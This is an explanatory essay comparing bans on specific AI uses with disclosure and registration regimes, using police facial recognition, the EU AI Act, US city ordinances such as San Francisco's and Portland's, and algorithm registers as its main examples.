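# Bans on specific AI uses compared with disclosure and registration rules

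## What a use ban and a disclosure regime are

Governments that want to limit what people do with artificial intelligence have two main tools. A *use-specific ban* forbids a named application of a technology but leaves the technology itself lawful. A *disclosure regime* permits the application on condition that its user or maker gives certain facts about it to the public, the people affected or a regulator. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, amended in July 2026, uses both tools, and American cities have used both to regulate police facial recognition. Face matching is a useful example because the same software can unlock a phone, which people welcome, and identify people at a demonstration, which they fear.

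### What a rule can attach to

Suppose a legislature worries about the demonstration. Before it drafts anything it has to choose what the rule will attach to, and it has four candidates:

- The capability, which here is the algorithm that scores how alike two faces are. A rule on the capability restricts who may build or train such software, whatever they mean to do with it.
- The product, which is the camera system that a vendor sells with the algorithm inside. A rule on the product takes effect at the sale.
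- The use, which is identifying marchers. The same camera system may go on opening office doors.
- The actor, which is the police. A shop or a newspaper may remain free to do what an officer may not.

Most real rules combine different kinds of restriction. In 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law, added prohibitions that include one on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *Providers*, the parties that develop a system and put it on the market, may still develop the technical capability to generate images. But they may not market a system intended for making such sexual images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The rule restricts use more lightly, since a *deployer*, the party that uses a system, breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of making such images.

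The Act's scope determines which actors have duties. A person who uses AI in a purely private, non-professional way has no duties as a deployer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the example of someone who runs facial recognition at home. The supplier of that software still has a provider's duties.

Each choice of what to regulate has drawbacks. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, advocates of rules on use want developers to be free to experiment, while advocates of rules on models want the burden to fall on a few developers so that everyone else can use the technology as they see fit. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt both arguments. They argue that rules on use can deter adoption by raising costs for every user, which in turn hurts developers. Rules on models need a measurable proxy for danger, and the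 proxy becomes outdated. They give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. In September 2024, the same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many of the largest ones at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the large companies at the frontier, which is a rule on actors. Their proposal explicitly excludes narrow systems such as facial recognition, so it does not settle how to regulate the use of facial recognition on the marchers.

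Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives a reason why rules on use came first and why they may now be under strain. Before ChatGPT, most AI systems did one job, inside a bank or an employer that the state already knew about. A general-purpose model isn't tied to one job or setting, and she compares it to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that run on it. Use bans can still cover general-purpose systems, and the European Commission applies the Act's prohibitions to them in its guidelines, but the regulator no longer has a short list of buyers and sellers to monitor.

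### Who receives the disclosure

"Transparency" is a loose term for disclosure. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) used 100 indicators to score ten AI developers on transparency (the average was 37), and they urged policymakers to be more precise about what they mean by the term. For a comparison with bans, it is most useful to classify disclosure by audience, because what people can do with the information depends on who receives it.

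The narrowest audience for disclosure is the person affected. Under the AI Act, a *high-risk system* is one that the law allows subject to duties such as documentation and human oversight. Deployers that use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. A notice may contain little information. Deployers of emotion-recognition systems, for example, must inform the people exposed to them but, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, need not explain what the system is for. A notice is also most useful to people who have an alternative, and a marcher who reads that the cameras ahead use facial recognition can avoid being recognised only by going home.

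A public register reaches people who were never in front of the camera, such as journalists and researchers. *Registration* means disclosure by entry in an official list, usually before anyone uses the system. In the EU, providers enter most kinds of high-risk system in a database before marketing them, and public bodies enter their own use. Part of the database is not public. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49*, entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Registering a police face-matching system therefore informs only those officials.

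Some disclosure rules are meant to inform officials. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers of the most advanced models tell a national registry how large each model is, what data went into it, how they tested it and what risks they know of. The registry would keep this information confidential. Its purpose is what Hadfield calls legibility to the state, and she treats transparency to the public as a separate project that governments can pursue in parallel. Confidentiality lets firms be frank about trade secrets, but it also means the public must rely on officials to read the reports and act on them.

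Finally, a rule can require a label on the output. Under the AI Act, providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video, and deployers must label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special tools. The Commission says explicitly that the provider's hidden mark does not fulfill the deployer's duty. Labels suit media that circulate, but they do little about face matching, whose output is a name on an officer's screen.

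The labelling rules have applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for the machine-readable marks on older systems. The EU postponed the duties on deployers of high-risk systems in listed areas such as biometrics until 2 December 2027, so their effects are not yet known.

### Where a ban and a disclosure regime meet

Statutes blend the two tools, although in theory they are opposites. One example is the AI Act's rule on *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. Under the Act, identification is *real-time* when the matching happens without significant delay, and *post* when it happens later, from recorded material. Article 5 bans real-time identification in public places for law enforcement, except to find missing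 people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in listed serious offences.

A police force that wants to rely on an exception must disclose a good deal. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, sets out the steps. National law must first allow the use. The force then assesses the effect on fundamental rights, registers the system and obtains authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. It notifies two regulators of each use. Those regulators report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes aggregated figures. In an emergency, the force may start before obtaining authorisation, provided it requests it within 24 hours. For the excepted cases, the prohibition is therefore a licensing scheme with reporting duties. Post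 identification by the same force, perhaps with the same algorithm, is permitted as a high-risk use, with its own authorisation rule and annual reports.

Registration rules can also act as bans. A public body that finds a high-risk system missing from the EU database "shall not use that system". Hadfield's registry would go further, although registering would require only disclosure and would not involve a safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, so officials could halt a model's deployment by suspending its entry, a power she calls an off-switch.

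A pure ban prohibits police from using a system even if they disclose everything about it. Under a pure disclosure regime, full disclosure is enough, and no official can refuse permission. Under a mixed rule, someone reviews the disclosed facts and may refuse. A judge does this under Article 5, and a city council does it under some American ordinances that require police to publish an impact report and win a vote before using surveillance technology. How closely a mixed rule resembles a ban depends on how often the reviewer refuses, which can't be learned from the text of the rule.

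### Two ways for a rule to fail

*Capability diffusion* is the spread of an ability to more actors as it becomes cheaper, easier to use or freely downloadable. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) describes one cause, the access effect, in which better methods reduce the data needed for a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. The same improvement lets those who already have plenty of data achieve higher performance, which is the performance effect. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, apply both effects to computing power and list routes of diffusion that involve no training, including access to someone else's model over the internet, industrial espionage and the public release of a model's parameters. A model whose parameters have been publicly released is an *open-weight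 model*, which anyone can download and run outside its maker's control.

The fall in cost can be steep. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) puts the computing bill for training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 at no less than $4.6 million, and reports that within two years the company Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. The same work draws the consequence for regulators: rules tied to a fixed level of capability bind more and more small actors, in the end perhaps individual citizens. (Some writers use "diffusion" for something else. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) it refers to the combined effects of many deployed systems, such as cascading failures in financial markets.)

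Suppose a country bans its police from identifying marchers by their faces, and the law has no loopholes. When it passes, only two police forces can afford the equipment. Five years later, a free phone app does the same job. An employer uses it on photographs of a march to look for staff, and a rival political group uses it to make a list of marchers. The marchers are identified even though the police obey the law. The country could extend the ban to everyone, but its inspectors would then have to monitor every phone owner instead of two police forces supplied by one vendor.

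*Definitional evasion* means keeping the substance of a regulated activity while changing its form or label so that the legal definition no longer fits. The idea predates AI law. McBarnet (2006), in *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?*, examined "creative compliance", in which businesses follow the letter of the law while working around it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) maps ways firms might place their technology outside the AI Act's definitions. In a second invented country, the law forbids police to use software that "identifies a person from an image of the face". One force has its supplier change the display so that the software returns ten photographs in order of likeness, without names, and an officer clicks on one. The force calls this photo search and maintains that the officer does the identifying.

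In the second country, the technology stayed scarce and expensive, but a single force with a cooperative supplier was able to get around the rule. In the first, nobody acted in bad faith and the rule's wording didn't matter. A rule can withstand evasion but not a fall in the technology's price, or the reverse. A legislature can respond to evasion by redrafting the rule, but once an app is free, redrafting won't bring back the high price that limited its use.

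Fixing one problem can make the other worse. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) calls a definition under-inclusive when it misses cases it should catch, and over-inclusive when it covers cases that need no regulation. A legislature that widens a definition to stop photo search risks making it over-inclusive, and each new group of people the rule covers is another to supervise as the tool spreads. A vague definition would not help either. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, nobody can enforce or comply with a rule on a category without some way to tell what falls inside it.

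Disclosure regimes face both tests as well. A firm can rename its tool to stay off a register. The EU partly addresses this problem. A provider that decides its system falls outside the high-risk category because it poses no significant risk must still document that judgment and register the system. Diffusion is a harder problem for a register. Officials can read a list of ten vendors, but they would learn very little from a list of ten million users, even if all of them registered.

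People who argue about these tools take three broad positions. Some want legislators to ban the worst applications by name, because telling people about the cameras does little for someone the police wrongly identify. Others would permit most applications but require disclosure, because lawmakers can learn which ones to ban only by seeing them in use. A third group would follow the Chemical Weapons Convention in combining a ban defined by purpose with compulsory declarations. Their factual disagreements are about whether users can escape a rule by relabelling what they do, and whether a ban holds when the agency it binds can borrow the tool from one it does not bind. They also disagree about whether having to disclose a practice changes it, and how effective any of these rules would remain once the capability is cheap and almost everyone has it.

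## The case for banning specified uses

Advocates of banning specific AI uses have made police facial recognition their main test case. Many of them work for civil liberties groups, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in the United States, and European Digital Rights (EDRi). Two American academics, the lawyer Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger, have developed much of the theory.

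Supporters of banning face recognition differ on which uses to ban. EFF wants governments to stop using the technology. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) opposes scanning crowds in public places and treats phone unlocking and passport gates as a different matter. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) call for a ban on police use but conclude more broadly that there is "no future in which we are, on whole, better off" with face recognition.

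Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a US Senate subcommittee that legislators are wrong to treat technology as neutral and regulate only what people do with it. He argued that face recognition makes people easier to watch and so gives power to whoever is watching. But most of the practices he asked the senators to prohibit are uses, including emotion recognition, predictive policing and fully automated hiring and firing.

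### Five arguments for prohibition

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for robbery in front of his wife and young daughters after a face-recognition error, and held him for almost 30 hours. A public notice that the police used such software would not have prevented this. Selinger and Hartzog, who cite his case, also quote the researcher Clare Garvie on a more dangerous error, in which a body camera wrongly flags a passer-by as a threat when the officer has an instant to decide whether to draw a gun. Notice can't undo harms like these. It may also discourage protest, since people who learn that police can identify marchers may stay at home.

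However, secrecy also does damage. ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous* describes the case of Willie Allen Lynch, whom Florida police picked out in 2015 by running a grainy phone photograph through a face-matching system. His lawyer learned of the search eight days before the trial, the court refused to order disclosure of the other possible matches, and Lynch received an eight-year sentence. A duty to disclose might have helped him. Hartzog accepts that transparency is necessary, but calls it a "half-measure" because it does not prevent or remedy harm without substantive rules.

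The second argument is that people cannot realistically avoid face recognition. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Facial-Recognition*, the technology can identify several people at once, from a distance and without their knowledge, which fingerprinting cannot. Selinger and Hartzog add that hiding one's face often looks more suspicious than covering one's hands. The FBI could also search far more photographs (about 640 million) than fingerprint records (145 million). EDRi reports that when London police tried out live face recognition, they stopped people who avoided the cameras or covered their faces, and fined some of them.

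Selinger and Hartzog (2019) argue in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* that consent is not an adequate safeguard. They say individuals can't see the risks clearly enough to agree to them. Even if they could, individual decisions wouldn't protect the collective interest in obscurity, which is the difficulty strangers have in identifying someone. This is a good argument against rules that rely on notice and consent, but a weaker one against rules that require a judge's approval. People can't opt out of wiretaps either, and American law permits those under strict conditions. Selinger and Hartzog themselves ask why Congress has no comparable rules for face recognition.

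Disclosure also leaves the work to the people under surveillance. In his testimony, Hartzog cites the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who observed that transparency requires individuals to find information about a system, interpret it and decide whether it matters. It also depends on their being able to compare systems and choose another, which people facing police cameras can't do. Hartzog believes companies have turned audits and assessments into box-checking because the profit from people's data far outweighs the effort of completing a checklist.

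This objection applies mainly to notices and public registers. A regulator with staff and legal powers can read disclosures on the public's behalf, and Hartzog agrees that lawmakers need some insight into how these systems work. A ban also leaves some of the burden on the public. EFF wants residents to enforce bans through lawsuits, but notes that it can be exceedingly difficult to identify the people whom police have subjected to face recognition.

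Another argument for bans is that a clear prohibition takes less work to enforce than a case-by-case test. San Francisco's law contains both. It is a *surveillance oversight ordinance*, a type of city law that requires an impact report and a council vote. Under the current code of the City and County of San Francisco (2019), a department that wants licence-plate readers must normally write a policy covering twelve subjects and an impact report covering at least six. A committee holds a public hearing. The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, then decides whether the benefits outweigh the costs, whether the policy safeguards civil liberties and whether any community would bear a disparate impact. For face recognition, officials need to check little more than whether a department has it or has used it.

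The approval procedure has also proved easier to weaken than the ban. Since amendments in 2024, San Francisco's police may adopt a new surveillance tool, submit a policy for it within a year, and keep using it unless the Board disapproves. The city's ban on face recognition is still in the code. This is evidence from only one city, and the argument rests on the structure of the rules rather than on measured enforcement costs. Each exception to a ban also makes its scope less clear. EFF warns that exceptions "can swallow any rule". EDRi holds that scanning crowds can never be necessary and proportionate, and fears that the wide exceptions in the EU's ban will legitimise the practice.

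The last argument is that infrastructure is easier to extend than to build. Hartzog and Selinger, in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, compare face recognition to the Trojan horse because people welcome it for sorting their photographs and finding missing children, and it is everywhere by the time a government uses it for other purposes. The history of photo databases gives this some support. Police now search for suspects among photographs that people had taken to get a driver's licence. Fortune (2019) cited a 2016 Georgetown study which found that one in two American adults was already in a face database open to law enforcement. The company Clearview AI built its own database by copying three billion pictures from the internet without asking anyone.

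Hartzog adds in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that benign uses of facial recognition accustom people to it, so they object less to the next use. Peter Trepp, who ran the facial recognition company FaceFirst, made a similar prediction in the ABA Journal, but offered it as reassurance. He said people had worried about security cameras twenty years earlier and "everyone got over all that".

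Hartzog's argument holds only if safeguards would fail to stop the spread of facial recognition and a ban would succeed. He tells lawmakers to reject the idea that any technology is inevitable. Vermont is an example, since it stopped face searches of its driver's licence database in 2017 after it became clear that they were illegal under state law. A city ban, however, comes after the cameras and photo databases are already in place. San Francisco still has its cameras, and the databases belong to other governments. The city gives up only the matching software, which a later council could add quickly.

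### The San Francisco ordinance, clause by clause

San Francisco's ban on the use of face recognition by city departments was the first in the United States. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) passed by ten votes to one on 4 June 2019. The Board found that the technology's tendency to endanger civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". The ban is one sentence, which makes it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or information obtained from it.

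The ban applies to city officials, departments, boards and commissions, including the police. It doesn't apply to shops, landlords, or state and federal agencies, and it exempts federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The District Attorney and the Sheriff can also be exempt when they investigate or prosecute, if they certify in writing that they need a specific technology and explain how the ordinance would obstruct them. If explaining this would obstruct their work, they may declare that instead. The certificate is a public record, and the Board may hold a hearing about it, but nothing in the text lets the Board refuse the exemption.

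The ordinance defines face recognition as any "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" from the face. The words "semi-automated" and "assists" would cover the imaginary police force that called its tool photo search, so simply renaming a tool would not avoid the ban. Software that reads emotions without establishing who someone is appears to fall outside the ban, although the city's approval procedure may still apply to it. Oakland's definition, which EFF recommends, also covers inferences about emotion and associations, and extends to the head and body. Even that definition may be too narrow. The law professor Frank Pasquale told the ABA Journal about pavement that tracks people by their gait and a military laser that recognises heartbeats, and warned that such tools could do the same job as face recognition.

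The four verbs cover more than buying a system. On an ordinary reading, "retain" stops a department from keeping software it already has, and "access" stops it from logging in to someone else's. The second half of the sentence, on information, matters most for small forces. Many have never owned a face-matching system and instead send photographs to state agencies or the FBI. EFF argues that a ban on the tool alone would therefore have little effect.

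In December 2019 the Board narrowed the sentence so that both halves refer to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, the new wording might not cover an app on an officer's own phone or a result from another agency's computer. But other clauses suggest that departments still may not ask for such results. A department that receives face-recognition results by accident doesn't break the ban if it did not request or solicit them and logs the event in its annual report. The first condition would make little sense if departments were free to ask.

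Even on the stricter reading, San Francisco's ban leaves a gap for face recognition searches that police did not request. EFF describes how San Francisco police circulated a bulletin with an unknown suspect's photograph, another agency ran face recognition on it without being asked, and the police used the result. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition* reports that they have also asked outside agencies for at least five searches. Berkeley's ordinance is stricter because staff must generally destroy such unsolicited information promptly and may not use it.

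The June text allowed any person to sue the city over any violation, after giving it 30 days' notice to correct the violation. The December amendment, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), limited lawsuits to people "affected" by a violation that the department has not corrected within the 30 days. A court can order the city to comply and must award legal costs to a plaintiff who wins, but the ordinance provides no damages. A department that runs one unlawful search, admits it and stops may well face no consequence beyond a notice on its website.

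### Portland, and how many places have bans

Portland, Oregon, went further, with its council voting unanimously for two ordinances. The city announced that the first, which bans use by its own bureaus, would take effect at once, and the second, which bans use by private businesses, on 1 January 2021. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, an American advocacy group, the first ordinance says city agencies may not "acquire, evaluate or use" the technology or direct outsiders to use it for them. The word "evaluate" rules out trials, which San Francisco's text does not explicitly mention.

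The second, more unusual ordinance, City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, applies to any person or company that uses face recognition in a place open to the public, such as a shop or hotel. It does not cover private homes, genuine clubs, or state and federal agencies. Its definition of face recognition is based on what engineers call a one-to-many search, in which software compares one face with a collection of faces, and expressly mentions results given as a ranked list of candidates. A camera that guesses a customer's age without searching a database seems lawful under this definition.

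Under Portland's law, anyone injured by a material violation can sue the business for their losses or $1,000 for each day of violation, whichever is greater. A shop that scanned faces for 30 days could owe one customer $30,000. In San Francisco, a resident who sued the city under its ordinance could win only a court order and legal costs. But the Portland customer has to find out about the scanning first, and the law doesn't require the shop to put up a sign, so a disclosure rule would make the ban easier to enforce.

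The Tenth Amendment Center objects that the ban on private use interferes with property rights. It would rather forbid private systems from sharing data with governments. That would address one of the fears behind these laws, that police will end up using private cameras, but it would not protect a shopper whom a store wrongly identifies as a thief.

In 2022 EFF counted 17 American communities with bans on government use of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reports that roughly 18 cities had banned police use by the end of 2020 and five more did so in 2021, but none in 2022 or the first half of 2023. About twenty places have therefore adopted a ban, in a country with thousands of police forces. The number in force now is uncertain, because some places have since repealed their bans and there seems to be no reliable tally more recent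 than 2023. The same kind of rule is spreading to other tools. The State Press' *Tempe passes Arizona's first ALPR ban, citing privacy concerns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Tempe prohibited its city agencies from using automatic licence-plate readers, which San Francisco permits subject to approval.

### Phones, unsolved cases and better software

San Francisco soon found that its ban was too broad. Its definition of face recognition includes verifying a person's identity as well as identifying someone, so the ban covered any city phone that could be unlocked by face. In December 2019 the Board voted unanimously to let departments keep such devices if the manufacturer built in the function, staff cannot delete it and the city needs the device for other essential work. Staff still may not use the face lock. For new purchases, officials must state in writing that they are not buying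 the device for its face recognition and that no version without it is available. Departments must certify their compliance every year and post the certificate online.

EFF accepts a more generous exemption, because some employees would otherwise leave phones full of residents' data unlocked. Portland exempts people who unlock their own devices. San Francisco's version also adds a few disclosure rules to the ban. All these fixes are based on the view that having the tool is often innocent and that a workable ban must consider purpose. Hartzog and Selinger have less room to accept that view, because they argue that harmless uses accustom people to harmful ones.

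Police and their supporters object that a ban leaves crimes unsolved. New York's police made nearly 3,000 arrests with the help of face recognition over five and a half years, according to a Georgetown report cited in the ABA Journal. Frank Noto, president of the community group Stop Crime SF, told the magazine that he preferred a moratorium to a permanent ban, which would rule out uses such as finding a kidnap victim or a person with dementia who has wandered from home. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank quoted in Fortune, thought good oversight and guidance would be enough.

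Arrest totals don't show how many suspects the police would have found anyway, or how many were guilty. Still, a ban surely leaves some cases unsolved, and its supporters can admit this. Lee Hepner, an aide to the supervisor who sponsored San Francisco's ban, said that the city had weighed public safety against privacy and the chilling effect on society. His argument concedes a real loss to public safety but holds that the ban is worth it.

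The San Francisco text is unclear about emergencies. One clause lets departments use surveillance technology for up to seven days, without following the rest of the chapter, when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. But the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter. A detective looking for a kidnapped child would need a lawyer to say which clause prevails, although a ban is supposed to be clear enough to follow without one.

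The remaining objection is that the software has improved. Advocates of bans have often cited a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems made more errors on women and on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether software could tell a face's gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. Trepp called such studies outdated, and the Security Industry Association, a trade group, pointed to university research in which four face-matching programs showed no such gap in accuracy. Portland acknowledged in its own ordinance that progress continues.

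Better software does not remove errors from very large searches. If a program wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million, a search of the FBI's 640 million photographs would produce about 640 false matches, and someone would have to rule them out. But Selinger and Hartzog argue that perfect accuracy might be more dangerous, because those in power would find the tool irresistible and use it more often. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, agrees that the risks to civil liberties grow as accuracy improves.

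If accuracy makes the technology worse, no test result can count in its favour, but wrongful arrests like that of Robert Williams also become a secondary reason for a ban, one that would lose force as the software improved. The case for a ban then depends mainly on intimidation and the abuse of power, which are harder to measure. For these harms, Selinger and Hartzog cite reports that police used face recognition to find and arrest people who protested against the death of Freddie Gray in police custody. Those reports are evidence that police have used the tool against protesters, but they don't show how many people stayed away from later marches because of it.

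## The case for disclosure and registration

Supporters of disclosure rules think officials should find out how people use a technology before deciding what to forbid. In their view, governments know very little about most uses of AI. Nobody has counted, for example, the people who stay away from marches because the police might identify them. These supporters are a looser group than the advocates of bans. City officials in Amsterdam and Helsinki publish lists of the algorithms their departments use, legislators in California and New York have imposed reporting duties on large AI developers, and academics such as Hadfield want a national registry of the most advanced models.

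### Finding out before forbidding

Hadfield argues that a state can't regulate what it can't see. Most technologies are easier to examine than AI. A safety agency can buy a car and crash it, and anyone can read a patent to learn how an invention works. But AI companies keep their most advanced models on their own computers and protect their methods as trade secrets. An outsider can test how a chatbot responds to questions about self-harm, but the test won't show how often users ask such questions or whether the company has since changed the model. Leading scientists also disagree about the danger. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks the idea is ridiculous. A legislature can't settle that disagreement, but it can require companies to report what they have found.

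Without such reports, lawmakers may restrict the wrong thing. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) recall that when a company announced the first synthetic life form in 2010, some people wanted to restrict access to the science in case amateurs used it to make bioweapons. Most of the amateurs turned out to be still learning the basics, and the feared disasters have not happened so far. Guha and colleagues also point out that disclosure needs less agreement than a ban. Lawmakers can require the police to disclose their use of face recognition if they agree that the public ought to know about it, whereas banning it requires broad agreement that it does more harm than good.

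Advocates of bans can reply that lawmakers already know enough from wrongful arrests to ban face recognition. The argument that lawmakers know too little to ban a use is weaker when that use has a record of harm than when a system is new and nobody can list its uses.

Supporters also expect registration rules to cover new products that a list of bans would miss. The EU's original list of prohibited practices did not mention apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, so legislators had to amend the Act in 2026. A rule requiring every seller of hiring software to register would cover a new product as soon as it appeared, because it applies to the whole field. Registration would not have stopped the nude pictures, though it might have alerted officials sooner.

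A register also lets useful applications continue. According to *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), an article on the Dutch government website Digital Government, public bodies in the Netherlands use algorithms to run traffic lights, predict congestion, profile people for risk and select tax returns. Banning all of these together would make little sense. Suzie Kewal, who heads algorithm policy at the interior ministry, describes registration as the start of a discussion about safeguards that may lead officials to discontinue some applications.

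Finally, publicity enables other people to act. The Dutch officials have in mind the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on risk-scoring software, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's work on digital rights, says citizens can't effectively challenge a decision if they don't know how officials reached it. Guha and colleagues cite American cases in which people who knew about such software went to court. In 2021 a federal court in New York ordered officials to give the plaintiffs' expert information about how COMPAS, a program that scores people's risk of reoffending, computes its scores. Such challenges can also fail, and in 2016 Wisconsin's highest court held that the use of a risk score in sentencing had not violated a defendant's rights.

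### From a published fact to a changed practice

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who ran a research project on transparency at Harvard, use the term *targeted transparency* for disclosure rules in which the government compels organisations to publish standardised information to reduce a specific risk. These rules rely on the reactions of the people who read the information. They differ from freedom-of-information law, which is based on the idea that openness is good in itself.

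*What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009) begins with restaurant inspections in Los Angeles County, where owners must display their kitchen's inspection grade in the window. Customers who see a C and understand it eat elsewhere, and the owner works out why they are leaving and cleans the kitchen. Disclosure doesn't lead to a cleaner kitchen in this way if customers can't see the grade or have no other restaurant nearby, or if the owner attributes the lost business to something else.

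Many policies fail at one of these steps. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen American and international policies and found that the information disclosed was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. It adds that officials must keep ahead of disclosers looking for loopholes. However, *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes some of the simple rating systems, such as stars for car safety and grades for restaurants, as highly effective.

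When a police force is the discloser, the chain is most likely to break at the step where people choose differently, because residents can't choose another force. They can complain, sue or vote, or a journalist can investigate, and Weil and colleagues allow for this by including third parties in the chain. But political pressure works more slowly than the loss of customers, and the groups that apply it may not want what the affected people want.

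Disclosure sometimes leads managers to change a practice before anyone objects, because they expect objections. When American law made chemical companies disclose their toxic pollution, some cut it before the public or the press reacted, and water agencies that had to disclose contaminants also acted early. This matters for algorithm registers because few residents are likely to read them. Expecting scrutiny can also have bad effects. Hospitals that must report some aspects of patient safety may neglect the aspects they don't report, or turn away high-risk patients to protect their figures.

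Weil and colleagues accept that a ban may be better than disclosure when people would react differently to the information and some would be left exposed to an unacceptable hazard. Their example is mercury in food, where a label would protect only the shoppers who read it and could afford something else. People who want to ban face recognition could make much the same argument about a notice for police cameras.

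### Who must declare what, and when

AI disclosure regimes differ considerably in what they require and in what happens to those who ignore them. The table lists the main designs and the step at which each seems most likely to fail.

| Design | Who declares | What, and when | Penalty | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Helsinki registers, 2020 | City departments | Purpose, data, human oversight and risks, from the pilot stage | None | Changed choices, since residents have no alternative |
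| Dutch Algorithm Register | Public bodies at every level | What the algorithm does, where, and with what safeguards | No general fine | Disclosure, if bodies leave systems out |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments and some agencies | Purpose, role in decisions, data and risks, for tools in pilot or use | None in statute | Disclosure, for the same reason |
| US surveillance oversight ordinances | City agencies, including police | Impact report and use policy, normally before acquisition | Varies, often a court order | Changed choices, if the council never refuses |
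| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most heavily trained models | Safety framework, a report with each new model, and serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Response, since the law sets no safety standard |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar, with faster incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Response, for the same reason |
| EU database | Providers, and public bodies that deploy | Identity, purpose and status, before marketing or use | For high-risk providers, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Notice, where entries are secret |

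The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers were the first of their kind. Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020), in *Public AI Registers*, recommend that each entry begin by explaining plainly what the system is for, whom it affects and how it works. An entry on parking control, for example, would explain that the city limits the number of parked cars to keep the streets liveable. Further headings cover the responsible official, the suppliers, the data, tests for unfair bias, human oversight, and the trade-offs the city made between risks and benefits.

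Haataja and colleagues also wanted the registers to improve the cities' own record-keeping. They report that many government algorithms had no such documentation, or none that anyone outside the development team could see. A department that has to name a responsible official must first appoint one, which is useful even if no resident reads the entry. However, every system listed in 2020 had at least reached the pilot stage and most were already in use, so residents could comment only after the city had spent money. The cities hoped to list systems earlier, and stated that a register does not by itself solve the harms of algorithms.

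The Dutch national algorithm register absorbed Amsterdam's register on 1 January 2025. By April 2026 it held more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 organisations, and the ministry was aiming for 1,600 by the end of the year, according to Digital Government. That is an average of fewer than three algorithms per organisation. The total doesn't show whether organisations have left any out, though a small municipality may have only two or three worth listing. The ministry has asked the government's audit service to examine how consistently organisations fill in their entries.

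Britain's standard dates from 2021, and the government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. The requirement is a matter of policy, so a department that omits a tool disobeys a government instruction but does not violate a statute. The public can check the entries in either country's register but cannot easily tell when one is missing.

American surveillance oversight ordinances address the problem of choice by sending the report to a body that can reject the technology, which in San Francisco is the Board of Supervisors. New York City's POST Act of 2020 can require almost the same document, but it gives the city council no power to reject the technology. The police must publish an impact and use policy 90 days before they start using a new surveillance technology, and they must accept comments.

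California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed his veto of SB 1047 and kept that bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, but replaced most of the safety duties with disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

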